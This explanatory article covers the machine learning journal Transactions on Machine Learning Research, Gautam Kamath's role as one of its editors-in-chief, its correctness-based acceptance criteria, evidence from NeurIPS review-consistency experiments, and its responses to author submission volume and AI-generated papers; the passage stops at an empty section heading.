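# Gautam Kamath and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research

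## What is TMLR, and what part has Gautam Kamath played in it?

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is an online journal for research on machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data. It opened to submissions in March 2022 and takes papers all year round. It accepts papers mainly on whether the evidence supports their claims, even if the results are modest. Volunteers run it, and it is free for both authors and readers. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who works on data privacy and robust statistics, is one of its five editors-in-chief. He was not one of the founders. He first worked for TMLR as an action editor, handling individual submissions, and became an editor-in-chief sometime between 2022 and the end of 2024.

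### Conferences, JMLR and OpenReview

Machine learning researchers build their reputations mainly on conference papers, whereas researchers in most sciences rely on journal articles. Three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, carry most of the prestige, and each has a fixed deadline. Thousands of papers arrive at once, volunteers review them over the next few months, and the organisers publish the ones they accept. A group whose paper is rejected usually waits for the next conference and starts again with new reviewers.

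The organisers of NeurIPS (2026) describe journals as accepting papers "on a rolling schedule outside of the conference cycle". Editors consider each paper when it arrives, and no yearly deadline cuts the discussion short.

The best-known journal in the field is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). Leslie Kaelbling, a computer science professor at MIT, founded it in 2000 so that anyone could read new research on the web for free. The leading journal at the time, *Machine Learning*, belonged to the Dutch publisher Kluwer, which charged institutions $1,050 a year and kept the copyright. In 2001 thirty-nine members of its editorial board, about two-thirds, resigned in support of Kaelbling's journal. Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, worried that without the space limits of print "there's always a temptation to accept rather than reject", according to a *Boston Globe* article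 from that November included in JMLR's own history of the episode. By 2022 JMLR was publishing more than 250 papers a year, according to *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022).

People around JMLR were thinking about sister publications long before TMLR was announced. Around 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, suggested the name "Transactions in Machine Learning Research" for what became JMLR's series of conference proceedings. In 2015 one idea under discussion was a journal with a principle close to TMLR's, in the style of PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal that publishes sound work regardless of its importance.

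TMLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that manages submissions and can make papers, reviews and authors' replies public. The big conferences use it too. TMLR also publishes its papers there. The journal has no issues or annual volumes in the usual sense, so each accepted paper appears on its own OpenReview page with the reviews attached.

### The founding

Kyunghyun Cho of NYU, Raia Hadsell of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Hugo Larochelle, now at the Montreal institute Mila, founded TMLR. They announced it in December 2021, at the time of that year's NeurIPS, in response to the strain that growth had put on machine learning conferences. By 16 December, Data Science Weekly had included the news among the editor's picks in *Issue 421* (2021).

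The founders opened the journal to submissions on 24 March 2022. Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022), in *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, reported that they had recruited more than 150 action editors and more than 1,500 reviewers. An action editor takes charge of a submission, finds at least three reviewers for it and makes the decision. With strict quotas on everyone's workload, the founders estimated that this team could handle 150 submissions a month. That is about one new paper a month for each action editor and, at three reviews a paper, about one review every three months for each reviewer. If more papers came in, the founders planned to close submissions for a while rather than slow down reviews or raise the quotas.

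The founders meant TMLR to complement JMLR, and both journals belong to Journal of Machine Learning Research Inc., according to TMLR's *Contact Information* page. According to its home page, TMLR is a place for the shorter manuscripts that researchers usually send to conferences. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rule out papers that have already appeared at a conference, even in the expanded form that many journals welcome, so a research group has to choose between TMLR and a conference for each piece of work.

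TMLR began publication in June 2022, according to its entry in the international register of periodicals, ISSN Portal's *Transactions on machine learning research*. Its 2022 volume includes "Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks", by Yiwei Lu, Kamath and Yaoliang Yu, according to the bibliography dblp's *Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Volume 2022*. Data poisoning means slipping corrupted examples into a model's training data, and an indiscriminate attack tries to make the model worse overall instead of causing one chosen mistake.

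### Kamath's route to editor-in-chief

Kamath was also one of the journal's early action editors. An old copy of TMLR's board page, on an MIT server, has his name in the list, with "Robustness, data privacy" as his fields. The copy has no date of its own, but the copy of TMLR's policies beside it on the server is from 2022. Yu, his co-author on the poisoning paper, is in the same list. (Under those policies, a paper by an action editor goes to a different action editor with no conflict of interest.)

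Kamath came to the journal from theoretical computer science. After a doctorate at MIT he joined the University of Waterloo, where much of his research was on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing any one person's data barely affects the output of a statistical analysis. The 2020 US census used some of his work on differential privacy, according to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath receives Ontario Early Researcher Award* (2025). His other main subject is robust statistics, the study of how to get good estimates from data that somebody has partly corrupted. He won two honours for it in 2026, the Presburger Award for young theorists (NYU Courant, *Incoming Professor Gautam Kamath Receives 2026 EATCS Presburger Award*) and the Gödel Prize (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin computer scientist Gautam Kamath wins Gödel Prize*).

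In April 2026 Kamath announced on his home page that he would move that September to the Courant Institute, which houses NYU's computer science department. Ramesh (2026), in *NYU Courant inducts Indian American computer science scholars*, reported his arrival on 2 September, and NYU's *All Faculty* list includes him as an assistant professor of computer science from that month. TMLR's board page still listed him at Waterloo in November, most likely because nobody had updated the entry.

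It is less clear when Kamath became an editor-in-chief. TMLR's news page has dated notices welcoming three of his present colleagues, but none for him. His home page lists the post without a start date, and the Vector Institute's *Gautam Kamath* profile doesn't give one either. The best evidence is the journal's contact page, which lists Cho, Kamath, Larochelle and Naila Murray, a researcher at Meta, as editors-in-chief. These four can only have served together in 2024, since Murray joined in January of that year and Cho left at the end of it. Kamath also signed the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024), written in mid-December. He was therefore appointed after the early board page, which is probably from 2022, and no later than December 2024.

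Cho and colleagues mentioned no new editor-in-chief arriving during 2024 when they went through the year's changes to the editorial team. This is very weak evidence that Kamath was already in place when the year began, because they also left out Murray's arrival that January.

### The succession

The three founders left one at a time. Murray replaced Hadsell in January 2024. Nihar B. Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies peer review, replaced Cho in January 2025. Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal, a business school, replaced Larochelle in January 2026, when his term ended. Shah and Charlin, like Kamath, are on the early list of action editors. All three founders now sit on the journal's advisory board.

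| Editor-in-chief | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Raia Hadsell | 2022 (founder) | 2023 |
| Kyunghyun Cho | 2022 (founder) | 2024 |
| Hugo Larochelle | 2022 (founder) | 2025 |
| Gautam Kamath | between 2022 and December 2024 | in post |
| Naila Murray | January 2024 | in post |
| Nihar B. Shah | January 2025 | in post, term runs to the end of 2027 |
| Laurent Charlin | January 2026 | in post |
| Yoshitomo Matsubara | probably after November 2025 | in post |

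Kamath seems to have filled a new, fourth seat rather than replacing a departing editor, since Murray took Hadsell's place and Cho and Larochelle were both still there in 2024. Matsubara, a researcher at Yahoo, is the fifth editor-in-chief. The news page doesn't mention his arrival, but he probably joined after late November 2025, when all the other editors-in-chief signed a joint announcement without him. The journal's policies still provide for only three editors-in-chief.

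Kamath may now be the longest-serving of the five, but his start date is missing. Shah and Charlin started after him, and Matsubara almost certainly did too. Murray started on or about 12 January 2024, so Kamath has served longest if he started before then, and Murray has if he started later in 2024.

### What an editor-in-chief does, and what Kamath has signed

The regular work of TMLR's editors-in-chief is to assign each new submission to an action editor, which should happen within a week. Under the journal's policies, the action editor ordinarily decides whether to accept the paper, not the editors-in-chief. They also have a say when an action editor wants to reject a paper for format violations before it reaches reviewers. They receive allegations of misconduct and can bar an offender from submitting for a fixed period. They can retract a published paper if its findings turn out to be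 wrong, whether through fraud or honest error, and authors must ask them before changing a published paper.

The editors-in-chief also help decide which accepted papers receive certifications, the labels TMLR uses as prizes. For several of these, an action editor's nomination needs the approval of at least one editor-in-chief. The highest, the Outstanding Certification, needs the approval of all the editors-in-chief. Editors-in-chief serve renewable terms of up to five years. They may submit papers to the journal, but when one does, the others choose an action editor who has no conflict of interest with any editor-in-chief. If Kamath submits a paper today, he therefore doesn't help choose who handles it.

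Most of this work is not publicly credited to anyone by name, and the few documents Kamath has signed are all joint. He signed the 2024 annual report with Cho, Larochelle, Murray and Paul Vicol, the managing editor. According to the report, when action editors began to run short that year, the team recruited more from among NeurIPS organisers who had already published in TMLR. They wrote down a policy on the use of language models after a handful of papers and reviews made them suspicious. They also applied to have the journal included in Scopus and Web of Science, two large citation databases, because some universities only count publications in indexed journals. Scopus approved the journal in January 2025.

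The other signed document is "TMLR Beyond PDF", a post of 25 November 2025 on TMLR's blog, by Vicol, Larochelle, Kamath, Murray and Shah. It introduced a web-based format in which authors can include interactive figures and videos. Kamath helped to launch the format, but the idea predates his time as editor-in-chief. When Hadsell and colleagues opened the journal, they said they were considering interactive submissions and would set up a committee to look into them.

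Announcements of TMLR's larger policy changes are signed only collectively, by "TMLR Editors-in-Chief". In October 2025 the journal joined the Journal-to-Conference Track, which lets authors present selected papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In June 2026 the editors announced annual limits on how many papers one author may submit. In July they began an experiment in which every submission gets one AI-generated review, restricted to soundness, alongside the human ones, and in August they gave clear writing more weight in the acceptance criteria. Kamath was an editor-in-chief throughout and shares responsibility for all four decisions, but the announcements don't show who proposed them or what position anyone took.

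Kamath's conference roles at best suggest that he had a part in TMLR joining the conference scheme. He joined ICML's board in July 2025, three months before TMLR signed up, and has held other conference roles, including chairing the committee for ICLR's outstanding paper awards in 2026. But many of TMLR's editors also work for the conferences, and the journal had been arranging for its authors to present at ICLR since 2023. Shah is the only one of the five to have published a post on the journal's blog under his name alone, in September 2026, about asking authors to discuss papers that were heading for rejection.

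## How does TMLR decide what to publish?

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions, and a paper needs a yes to both. In substance they are:

1. Does accurate and convincing evidence support the claims in the paper?
2. Would some people in TMLR's audience be interested in the findings, and does the paper communicate those findings clearly to its intended readers?

The question about evidence matters most. Reviewers judge a paper's evidence against its own claims, so a small claim needs less evidence than a large one. If a claim goes further than the evidence, the authors can fix this by running more experiments, as reviewers often ask, or by narrowing the claim. Suppose a group writes that its method speeds up language model training, but has only tried it on small models. The group can test large models too, which may cost more than it can afford, or it can write that the method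 speeds up training for small models.

The interest criterion is much easier to meet. The authors only need to make clear that some researchers in their area can learn something from the work. A reviewer who isn't sure whether anyone would be interested should assume that somebody would.

TMLR's editors keep the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" out of this test. They don't want reviewers to reject a paper because its method isn't new enough or falls short of the best score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods). They also regard judgements about a paper's likely impact as more speculative, and leave them to the certifications. Novelty still matters when authors say they were first, because that is a claim like any other. Under TMLR's policies, editors should not accept a paper that wrongly claims novelty over published work.

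In August 2026, TMLR made clear writing part of the question about interest. The earlier version, which is still in the reviewer guidelines, mentions clarity only as a quality of the evidence. Reviewers should object to bad presentation if it makes the work seriously hard to understand. A paper fails if human readers can't work out what problem it addresses or how the authors set up their experiments. The editors doubt that a fully AI-generated paper would currently pass.

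TMLR uses a class report to illustrate the question about interest. Students in a machine learning course rerun a published paper's experiments and write up the results. Everything in the report may be true, but an editor could reject it because a reader who knows the original paper learns almost nothing. A systematic reproducibility study also contains no new method, but it could be accepted because its lessons apply beyond the original experiments. For example, researchers might try the same method on ten other datasets, vary the settings, and find that the improvement disappears when training data are scarce. Anyone thinking of using the method would want to know that.

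### From submission to publication

Authors upload an anonymised PDF to OpenReview, using a required template. TMLR may reject a paper without review if they change the template's fonts or layout. The authors then get an email asking them to recommend suitable action editors, and the editors-in-chief assign one.

The rule against previously published work also covers parts of a paper. Authors may not reuse text, figures or results from a paper they have published, or are submitting in parallel, at another archival venue with peer review. Preprints and papers from non-archival workshops don't count as previous publications. TMLR lets authors post a preprint under their own names while reviewers read the anonymous version, as long as the submission doesn't link to the preprint.

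Authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names during the review. The action editor and the editors-in-chief can see who the authors are, and the authors know who their action editor is. When a signed preprint is online, double-blind review works only if reviewers don't look up the authors, and TMLR asks them not to. A reviewer who discovers the authors' identity by accident, and thinks it may influence the review, should tell the action editor.

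The action editor has a week from taking on a paper to check it and assign reviewers. TMLR lists missing anonymity, an altered template and overlap with published work as clear grounds for desk rejection. Under the current policies, the editor can also desk-reject a paper that is out of scope, that TMLR lacks the reviewers to handle, or that looks unlikely to meet the acceptance criteria. That last ground leaves a lot to one person's judgement, and outsiders can't check how editors use it because desk-rejected papers never become public.

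A paper that passes the check appears on OpenReview, without its authors' names, before anyone has reviewed it. Anyone with an OpenReview account can offer to review it, and the action editor decides whether to accept. Each paper has at least three reviewers, who have two weeks to review it, or four if the main text is longer than 12 pages. TMLR has no fixed maximum length.

On the review form, reviewers summarize the paper, answer yes or no to each of the two questions with reasons, and list the changes they want. They must say which changes are critical to their support and which would only improve the paper. The form has no score. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers don't recommend a decision at this stage so that they can keep an open mind while they talk to the authors.

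Authors see each review as soon as it arrives. The other reviewers and the public see the reviews only once all three are in, which keeps the reviews independent. A public discussion follows, and the authors can reply and revise the paper as often as they need to. The reviewers and the action editor can also talk privately, so the public record of a decision may be incomplete.

Two to four weeks after the third review, each reviewer recommends accept, leaning accept, leaning reject, or reject. The action editor consults these recommendations and should decide within a week of the last one and within five weeks of the start of the discussion.

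| Step | Time allowed | Weeks since submission |
|---|---|---|
| Editors-in-chief assign an action editor | 1 week | 1 |
| Action editor checks the paper and assigns reviewers | 1 week | 2 |
| Reviewers write their reviews | 2 weeks (4 if over 12 pages) | 4 |
| Authors and reviewers discuss the paper, and reviewers make recommendations | 2 to 4 weeks | 6 to 8 |
| Action editor decides | 1 week | 7 to 9 |

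The steps for a short paper are scheduled to take at most nine weeks, which is also TMLR's stated target. Cho and colleagues put the total at 60 to 70 days if everyone meets every deadline. ICML set a deadline of 28 January for its 2026 conference and planned to notify authors on 30 April, about 13 weeks later. A group that finished its paper in February had missed ICML for the year but could have submitted it to TMLR immediately. The only regular pause in TMLR submissions is in winter, and it lasted about five weeks from 2 December in both 2024 and 2025.

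The action editor can accept a paper as it is, accept it with minor revisions, or reject it. After acceptance, the authors prepare a final version with their names and a link to the reviews. The action editor checks this version, including any revisions, and TMLR then publishes it immediately.

A rejected paper stays on OpenReview with its reviews, as does a paper that its authors withdraw during review. After a rejection, authors can reveal their names, but then they can't submit a revised version to TMLR. If they stay anonymous, they can submit the revised version as a new submission, with a link to the old one and a description of the changes. Only the action editor sees the link, not the reviewers.

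### Limits on workload

TMLR gives reviewers two weeks, which is short for a careful review, and tries to compensate by limiting their workload. By default, a reviewer gets at most six papers a year, and only one at a time. An action editor gets twelve a year. Both can change their quota or mark themselves as temporarily unavailable. Within the quota, TMLR expects them to accept every paper in their field unless they have a good reason to decline, such as a conflict of interest.

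When the journal opened, Hadsell and colleagues said they would watch for authors who submitted a great many papers, in case individual limits became necessary. The editors announced such limits in June 2026. That same month, Shah (2026) proposed a formula for limits of this kind in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*

Shah objects that a flat cap treats a paper by ten people as if each of them had written it alone. A supervisor who reaches the cap can also block students from submitting their work. But if each paper's count toward the cap were split equally among its authors, anyone could submit far more papers by adding names to them.

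Shah's rule makes the cost fall slowly as the number of authors grows. The organisers choose N₁, the number of papers that someone who always writes alone may submit, and N∞, a ceiling that nobody can exceed with any number of coauthors. Each author starts with a budget of N₁, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) × 1/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a.

In Shah's example, N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20. A solo paper then counts as 1 toward its author's limit, and a paper with five authors counts as about 0.49 toward each author's limit. Someone who always works in groups of five could submit four papers, compared with two under a flat cap of two and ten under equal division.

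The term Hₐ comes from a model of how people assign credit for joint work. Researchers have checked the model against surveys in several fields. It gives the lead author on a paper with *a* authors 1/Hₐ of the credit, or about 44% with five authors. A lead author who added four unnecessary names to every paper could submit four papers instead of two, but would get only about 1.75 papers' worth of credit, less than the 2 they would get by writing two papers alone.

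### A sound paper with a disappointing score

Suppose a group invents a new way to train image classifiers. On a standard benchmark, its method labels 88% of the images correctly, compared with 91% for the best published method. The experiments are careful, and the group has worked out which kinds of image its method gets wrong and why. In the draft, the group describes its method as equal to the best available.

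At TMLR, the reviewers should answer no to the question about evidence and list correcting that description as a critical change. More experiments are unlikely to close a three-point gap, so the group rewrites the sentence to say that the method scores three points lower, and presents the error analysis as its main finding. The evidence now supports the claims. A reviewer's doubt that anyone will use a lower-scoring method isn't a valid reason to reject a paper at TMLR. Researchers working on similar methods could learn from the errors, so the action editor should accept the paper if it is clearly written.

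The paper would face further tests at a selective conference. In 2026 NeurIPS asks its reviewers to judge significance and originality as well as quality and clarity. Under significance, it asks whether a paper addresses a difficult task "in a better way than previous work", which this one doesn't do on the benchmark score. The paper could still be accepted, because reviewers can also give credit for a real advance in understanding, and ICLR tells its reviewers that significance doesn't necessarily require state-of-the-art results. But the group would have to convince reviewers that its analysis is important as well as correct. Presenting the paper as a negative result probably wouldn't help, because NeurIPS holds negative results to a high standard and wants them to be surprising.

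The group's chances would be uncertain at best. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in its main track in 2025, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The venue had room for more papers, and the chairs said they based their decisions on scientific merit, with space playing a negligible part. When reviewers disagreed about a paper, the chairs often looked for agreement between the area chair, whose role is much like an action editor's, and a more senior chair.

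Admitting the three-point gap would therefore remove the main obstacle to acceptance at TMLR. At NeurIPS, it would make the paper sounder but weaken the case that the paper is significant.

### Certifications

TMLR judges importance only for papers that it accepts, and it records the result as a certification. A Featured Certification is for contributions that are "significant" and "novel", words that do not appear in the acceptance criteria.

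| Certification | What it is for | Who awards it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | An exceptionally thorough or insightful survey of a topic | An action editor nominates, and at least one editor-in-chief approves |
| Reproducibility | A study of published work that adds substantial analysis or insight | An action editor nominates, and at least one editor-in-chief approves |
| Featured | A very high-quality paper, likely to earn a talk or spotlight at a top conference | An action editor nominates, and at least one editor-in-chief approves |
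| Expert | A paper by one of TMLR's highly rated reviewers | TMLR adds it on the basis of the author's reviewing |
| Outstanding | An exceptional paper with broad significance, equivalent to a conference's best paper | All the editors-in-chief approve it jointly |

Most of this judging happens around the time of acceptance. Reviewers can suggest a certification along with their final recommendation, and the action editor can propose one along with the decision. What sets the system apart from a conference's is that a low opinion of the paper's importance can't keep it out of the journal. A paper that gets no certification is still a full TMLR publication. (A separate certification, for presentation at conferences, has its own process.)

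The Expert Certification rewards an author's work as a reviewer, not the importance of the paper. Action editors must rate every review before they can enter a decision on OpenReview, which gives TMLR regular information about who reviews well. TMLR has published a list of Expert Reviewers for each year from 2023 to 2025. The 2023 list includes Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer.

The Survey and Featured labels can go to very different kinds of work. In its digest for 18 July, TMLR (2025) announced a Survey Certification for a review of research on reasoning in language models and a Featured Certification for a paper on the geometry of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise.

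The editors can award the Outstanding Certification a year or more after publication, when they have had time to see how other researchers respond to a paper. The first went to "A Generalist Agent" in July 2023. The 2025 award went to "Mantis", a paper on training models to work with several images at once. In 2024 the selection process also led the editors to give Featured Certifications to three finalists that had missed the top award.

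## Why judge correctness and not significance?

The founders gave their reasons for a new journal in December 2021, in a post titled *Announcing the Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The field had grown so fast that review websites were crashing and poster halls were overcrowded. Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle also passed on several criticisms of the top conferences:

- They are too exclusive.
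- They take too long to decide on a paper.
- They create stress around a handful of fixed deadlines.
- The quality of their reviewing seems to be falling.
- They don't do enough to bring out the most influential work.

Rolling submission deals with the delays and deadlines, whatever standard the reviewers apply. Data-centric Machine Learning Research, another journal in the JMLR family, has rolling submission but requires contributions to "meet a significance bar". A conference could also keep its yearly deadline and ask reviewers only whether papers are correct. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the 2021 NeurIPS review process, mention this option for NeurIPS in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) but don't endorse it.

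The correctness standard is a response to exclusivity. TMLR says it puts correctness above "subjective significance" to make room for topics that mainstream venues don't accept yet but that may matter later. This only makes sense if reviewers often fail to recognise important work. But addressing the complaint about influential papers means highlighting important work, which requires somebody to judge importance. The founders therefore introduced certifications to keep editorial opinion separate from the assessment of a paper's claims.

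Beygelzimer and colleagues name PLOS ONE as a model for this kind of reviewing. It launched in 2006, covers all the sciences, and leaves readers to judge importance after publication. TMLR is more cautious because its reviewers also judge whether anyone in its audience would be interested. PLOS ONE usually charges a fee for each paper it publishes, which gives it a financial reason to accept papers. TMLR charges nothing, so an extra paper only adds work for its volunteers.

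### The NeurIPS experiments

The case for TMLR's standard depends on reviewers often disagreeing about which papers deserve a place at a conference. NeurIPS has twice tested how often they agree. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees that any paper had a duplicate.

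| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Many of the disagreements were over borderline cases. In 2021 the area chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could go up or down a level. If the committees are counted as agreeing wherever such a change would have given them the same decision, the disagreement falls to 16%.

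The 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that this agreement was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for acceptance decisions. They concluded that accepting fewer papers would probably make NeurIPS more arbitrary, but that accepting more wouldn't make it much less arbitrary. TMLR therefore can't expect consistent decisions just from setting a lower bar, and any improvement has to come from asking reviewers a different question.

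*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) suggests that little has changed. It uses 134,912 public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend while submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the simulation gave 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, whereas the 2021 NeurIPS experiment gave 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers.

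NeurIPS decisions were about as inconsistent in 2014, with 1,678 submissions, as in 2021, with 9,122, so these numbers are little evidence that growth was ruining peer review. Reviews could still have become shallower or less helpful in ways that a consistency test doesn't detect. The better argument for TMLR is that selective reviewing was already unreliable before the field got so big.

To find where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, modelled each 2014 score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances, which measure how much each part spreads the scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. After they corrected for strictness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining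 variation.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of importance, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, this is the most direct evidence for TMLR's view that reviewers can't foresee which good papers will matter.

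Whether reviewers agree about correctness is much less clear. NeurIPS scores combine rigour with novelty and importance, so the experiments can't measure agreement on each separately. When the 2021 chairs asked for feedback on the split decisions, they learned that in some cases only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a flawed method. TMLR's reviewers can miss such errors too, but they are more likely to settle a dispute about correctness than one about whether a topic is interesting, because a reviewer can point to the faulty step and the authors can try to fix it.

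Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for rigour, clarity, originality and significance, which is similar to TMLR's use of separate questions. But they warn against removing subjective judgement altogether. Reviewers will always make mistakes, and if every committee makes the same ones, the same kind of paper is rejected every time. At TMLR that might be an ambitious paper with a promising idea and incomplete evidence. An enthusiastic conference committee might take a chance on it, whereas TMLR would normally require the authors to scale back their claims.

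### Kamath's paper on strict and lenient reviewers

Kamath has studied one source of the noise, which is miscalibrated reviewers, for example those who are consistently strict or lenient. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) considers what organisers can do about them. Shah is a co-author of the paper, which came out in January 2022, two months before TMLR opened.

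Organisers who know a reviewer is strict can adjust for it, but the adjustment may reveal who wrote the review. Suppose reviews are public but reviewers are anonymous, and the organisers accept a paper with one lukewarm review. Outsiders know the reviewer was either X, who is strict, or Y, who isn't. They can infer that it was X, because the organisers would have rejected the paper if the review had come from Y.

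The model has two papers and two reviewers, each of whom reads one paper. A paper's true quality θ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score is

s = β(θ) + ε,

where β describes how that reviewer distorts quality and ε is random noise. The organisers want to accept the better paper. An adversary knows the scores, both reviewers' habits, the organisers' method and the final decision, and tries to guess who reviewed what.

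In a simple case without noise, the strict reviewer takes off one point, the lenient one adds one point, and paper B scores 0.55 points more than paper A. If the strict reviewer read A, then A is the better paper by 1.45 points, but if the lenient reviewer read A, B is better. Given the scores, the first case is about three times as likely as the second, so an adversary who sees only the scores will guess that the strict reviewer read A and will be wrong 25% of the time.

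| What the organisers do | Organisers choose the worse paper | Adversary guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the better paper | 0% | 0% |
| Accept A if the strict reviewer read it, and otherwise accept A 40% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| Always accept A | 25% | 25% |

Ding and colleagues prove that no method can beat this trade-off. In cases like this one, each percentage point of privacy gained lowers accuracy by one percentage point, until the adversary can do no better than guess from the scores. If the same paper is better no matter who reviewed it, there is no conflict and the organisers can accept it. With noisy scores, the trade-off is still a straight line, but the organisers can no longer reduce their error to zero. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that achieve the best possible trade-off by adding randomness to decisions, much like a standard technique in differential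 privacy.

TMLR also makes reviews public and keeps reviewers anonymous, so it would face the same problem if it tried to correct for strictness. The correction would also have a limited effect. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' general strictness accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, and their personal opinions of particular papers for about 46%. The model also assumes that each paper has a single true quality, which is doubtful when reviewers disagree about what is important. Kamath and his co-authors don't discuss whether a journal should judge significance, so the paper shouldn't be read as his defence of TMLR's standard.

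### What readers and authors lose

Busy readers can infer from a conference acceptance that a few experts thought a paper was worth their attention. They can infer less from a TMLR acceptance. Ben-David worried in 2001 that a journal without space limits would be tempted to accept too much, and this concern applies even more to a journal that doesn't require significance. The NeurIPS evidence partly answers it, since conference review is so unreliable near the top. But the scores of rejected papers were somewhat related to later citations, so readers probably lose some useful information about weaker work.

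TMLR instead offers certifications, which bring back the judgements that its acceptance criteria leave out. Hadsell and colleagues compared the Featured Certification to selection for a talk or spotlight at a top conference, and those are the decisions on which the 2021 committees agreed least. There is no obvious reason why TMLR's editors should be more consistent. The defence is that mistakes do less damage, because a paper that is denied a certification is still published. This defence has been weaker since October 2025, when certifications began to determine which TMLR papers are eligible for presentation through the Journal-to-Conference Track.

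Reviewers could also judge significance under the guise of answering the question about interest, which TMLR concedes is "arguably a more subjective criterion". Public reviews probably discourage open appeals to novelty or benchmark scores. They are less useful against a reviewer who demands unusually strong evidence because they find the work unimportant, or an editor who desk-rejects a paper in private.

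For many authors, the biggest drawback of TMLR's standard is its effect on their careers. A selective conference paper impresses employers because most submissions fail, and TMLR can't offer that prestige without giving up its standard. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision makes a large difference. They also found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues, so for at least a third of them rejection mostly meant delay. These are good reasons for employers to change how they hire, but a student who needs a job next year still has to meet their current criteria. TMLR's certifications help a little, but only a minority of papers get them.

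### Papers that take an hour to write

Language models have worsened the drawbacks of not judging a paper's significance. In *Where we're at*, a message to an online discussion group, a researcher described asking the coding agent Claude Code to carry out a research project on its own. After about an hour, it had produced a paper that the researcher considered boring and rather thin, with experiments in only one domain, but free of major errors. The researcher thought it had a decent chance of being accepted at any of three conferences on games and AI.

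Conferences have this problem too, but TMLR has fewer grounds for rejecting such a paper. It can't reject the paper for being dull, and the authors could deal with the thin experiments by limiting their claims to the one domain. Each paper like this still takes the time of three reviewers and an action editor. In a related pattern at ICLR, about 20% of 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing team. Many of these were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but others were excellent, so banning them all would have excluded good work.

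TMLR allows authors to use language models as tools, but a model can't be an author. The authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including any plagiarism or invented facts. Low-quality papers that look largely machine-written get extra scrutiny for misconduct. Under an older, stricter answer on TMLR's questions page, authors must disclose the use of tools such as ChatGPT in a first-page footnote, and the ideas, claims and results are expected to come from humans. The main policies contain neither requirement, and the editors should make clear which version applies.

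By 4 August 2026, TMLR's editors had stated in the acceptance criteria that they doubted a fully AI-generated paper would currently pass. This is a prediction, not a ban, and it falls under the question about interest and clarity rather than the one about evidence. A machine-written paper can be correct, so the editors have to rely on the more subjective question of interest and clarity to keep out correct papers that nobody needs. They will have to rely on that question more as models get better at writing clearly and finding new results.

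The annual submission limits are a blunter defence. Single-author papers at TMLR had increased 13-fold in one year. Someone who always writes alone may now submit two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Active reviewers and action editors get double. These limits are generous enough to weaken the protection against padding author lists that Shah built into the original rule. By Shah's model of credit, a lead author who added eight unnecessary names to every paper could earn credit for about 3.2 papers a year, compared with 2 for working alone. But the eight extra people would use up their own allowances, and TMLR forbids listing anyone who didn't contribute.

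Reviewers can also use language models for tasks such as looking up notation or polishing their prose, but TMLR requires them to read the paper themselves and form their own opinion. Reviewers don't always follow such rules. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers detected language model use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use them. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. TMLR's rule would be harder to enforce, because it allows machine-polished prose and it is difficult to prove that a reviewer never formed an opinion.

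## How has TMLR fared?

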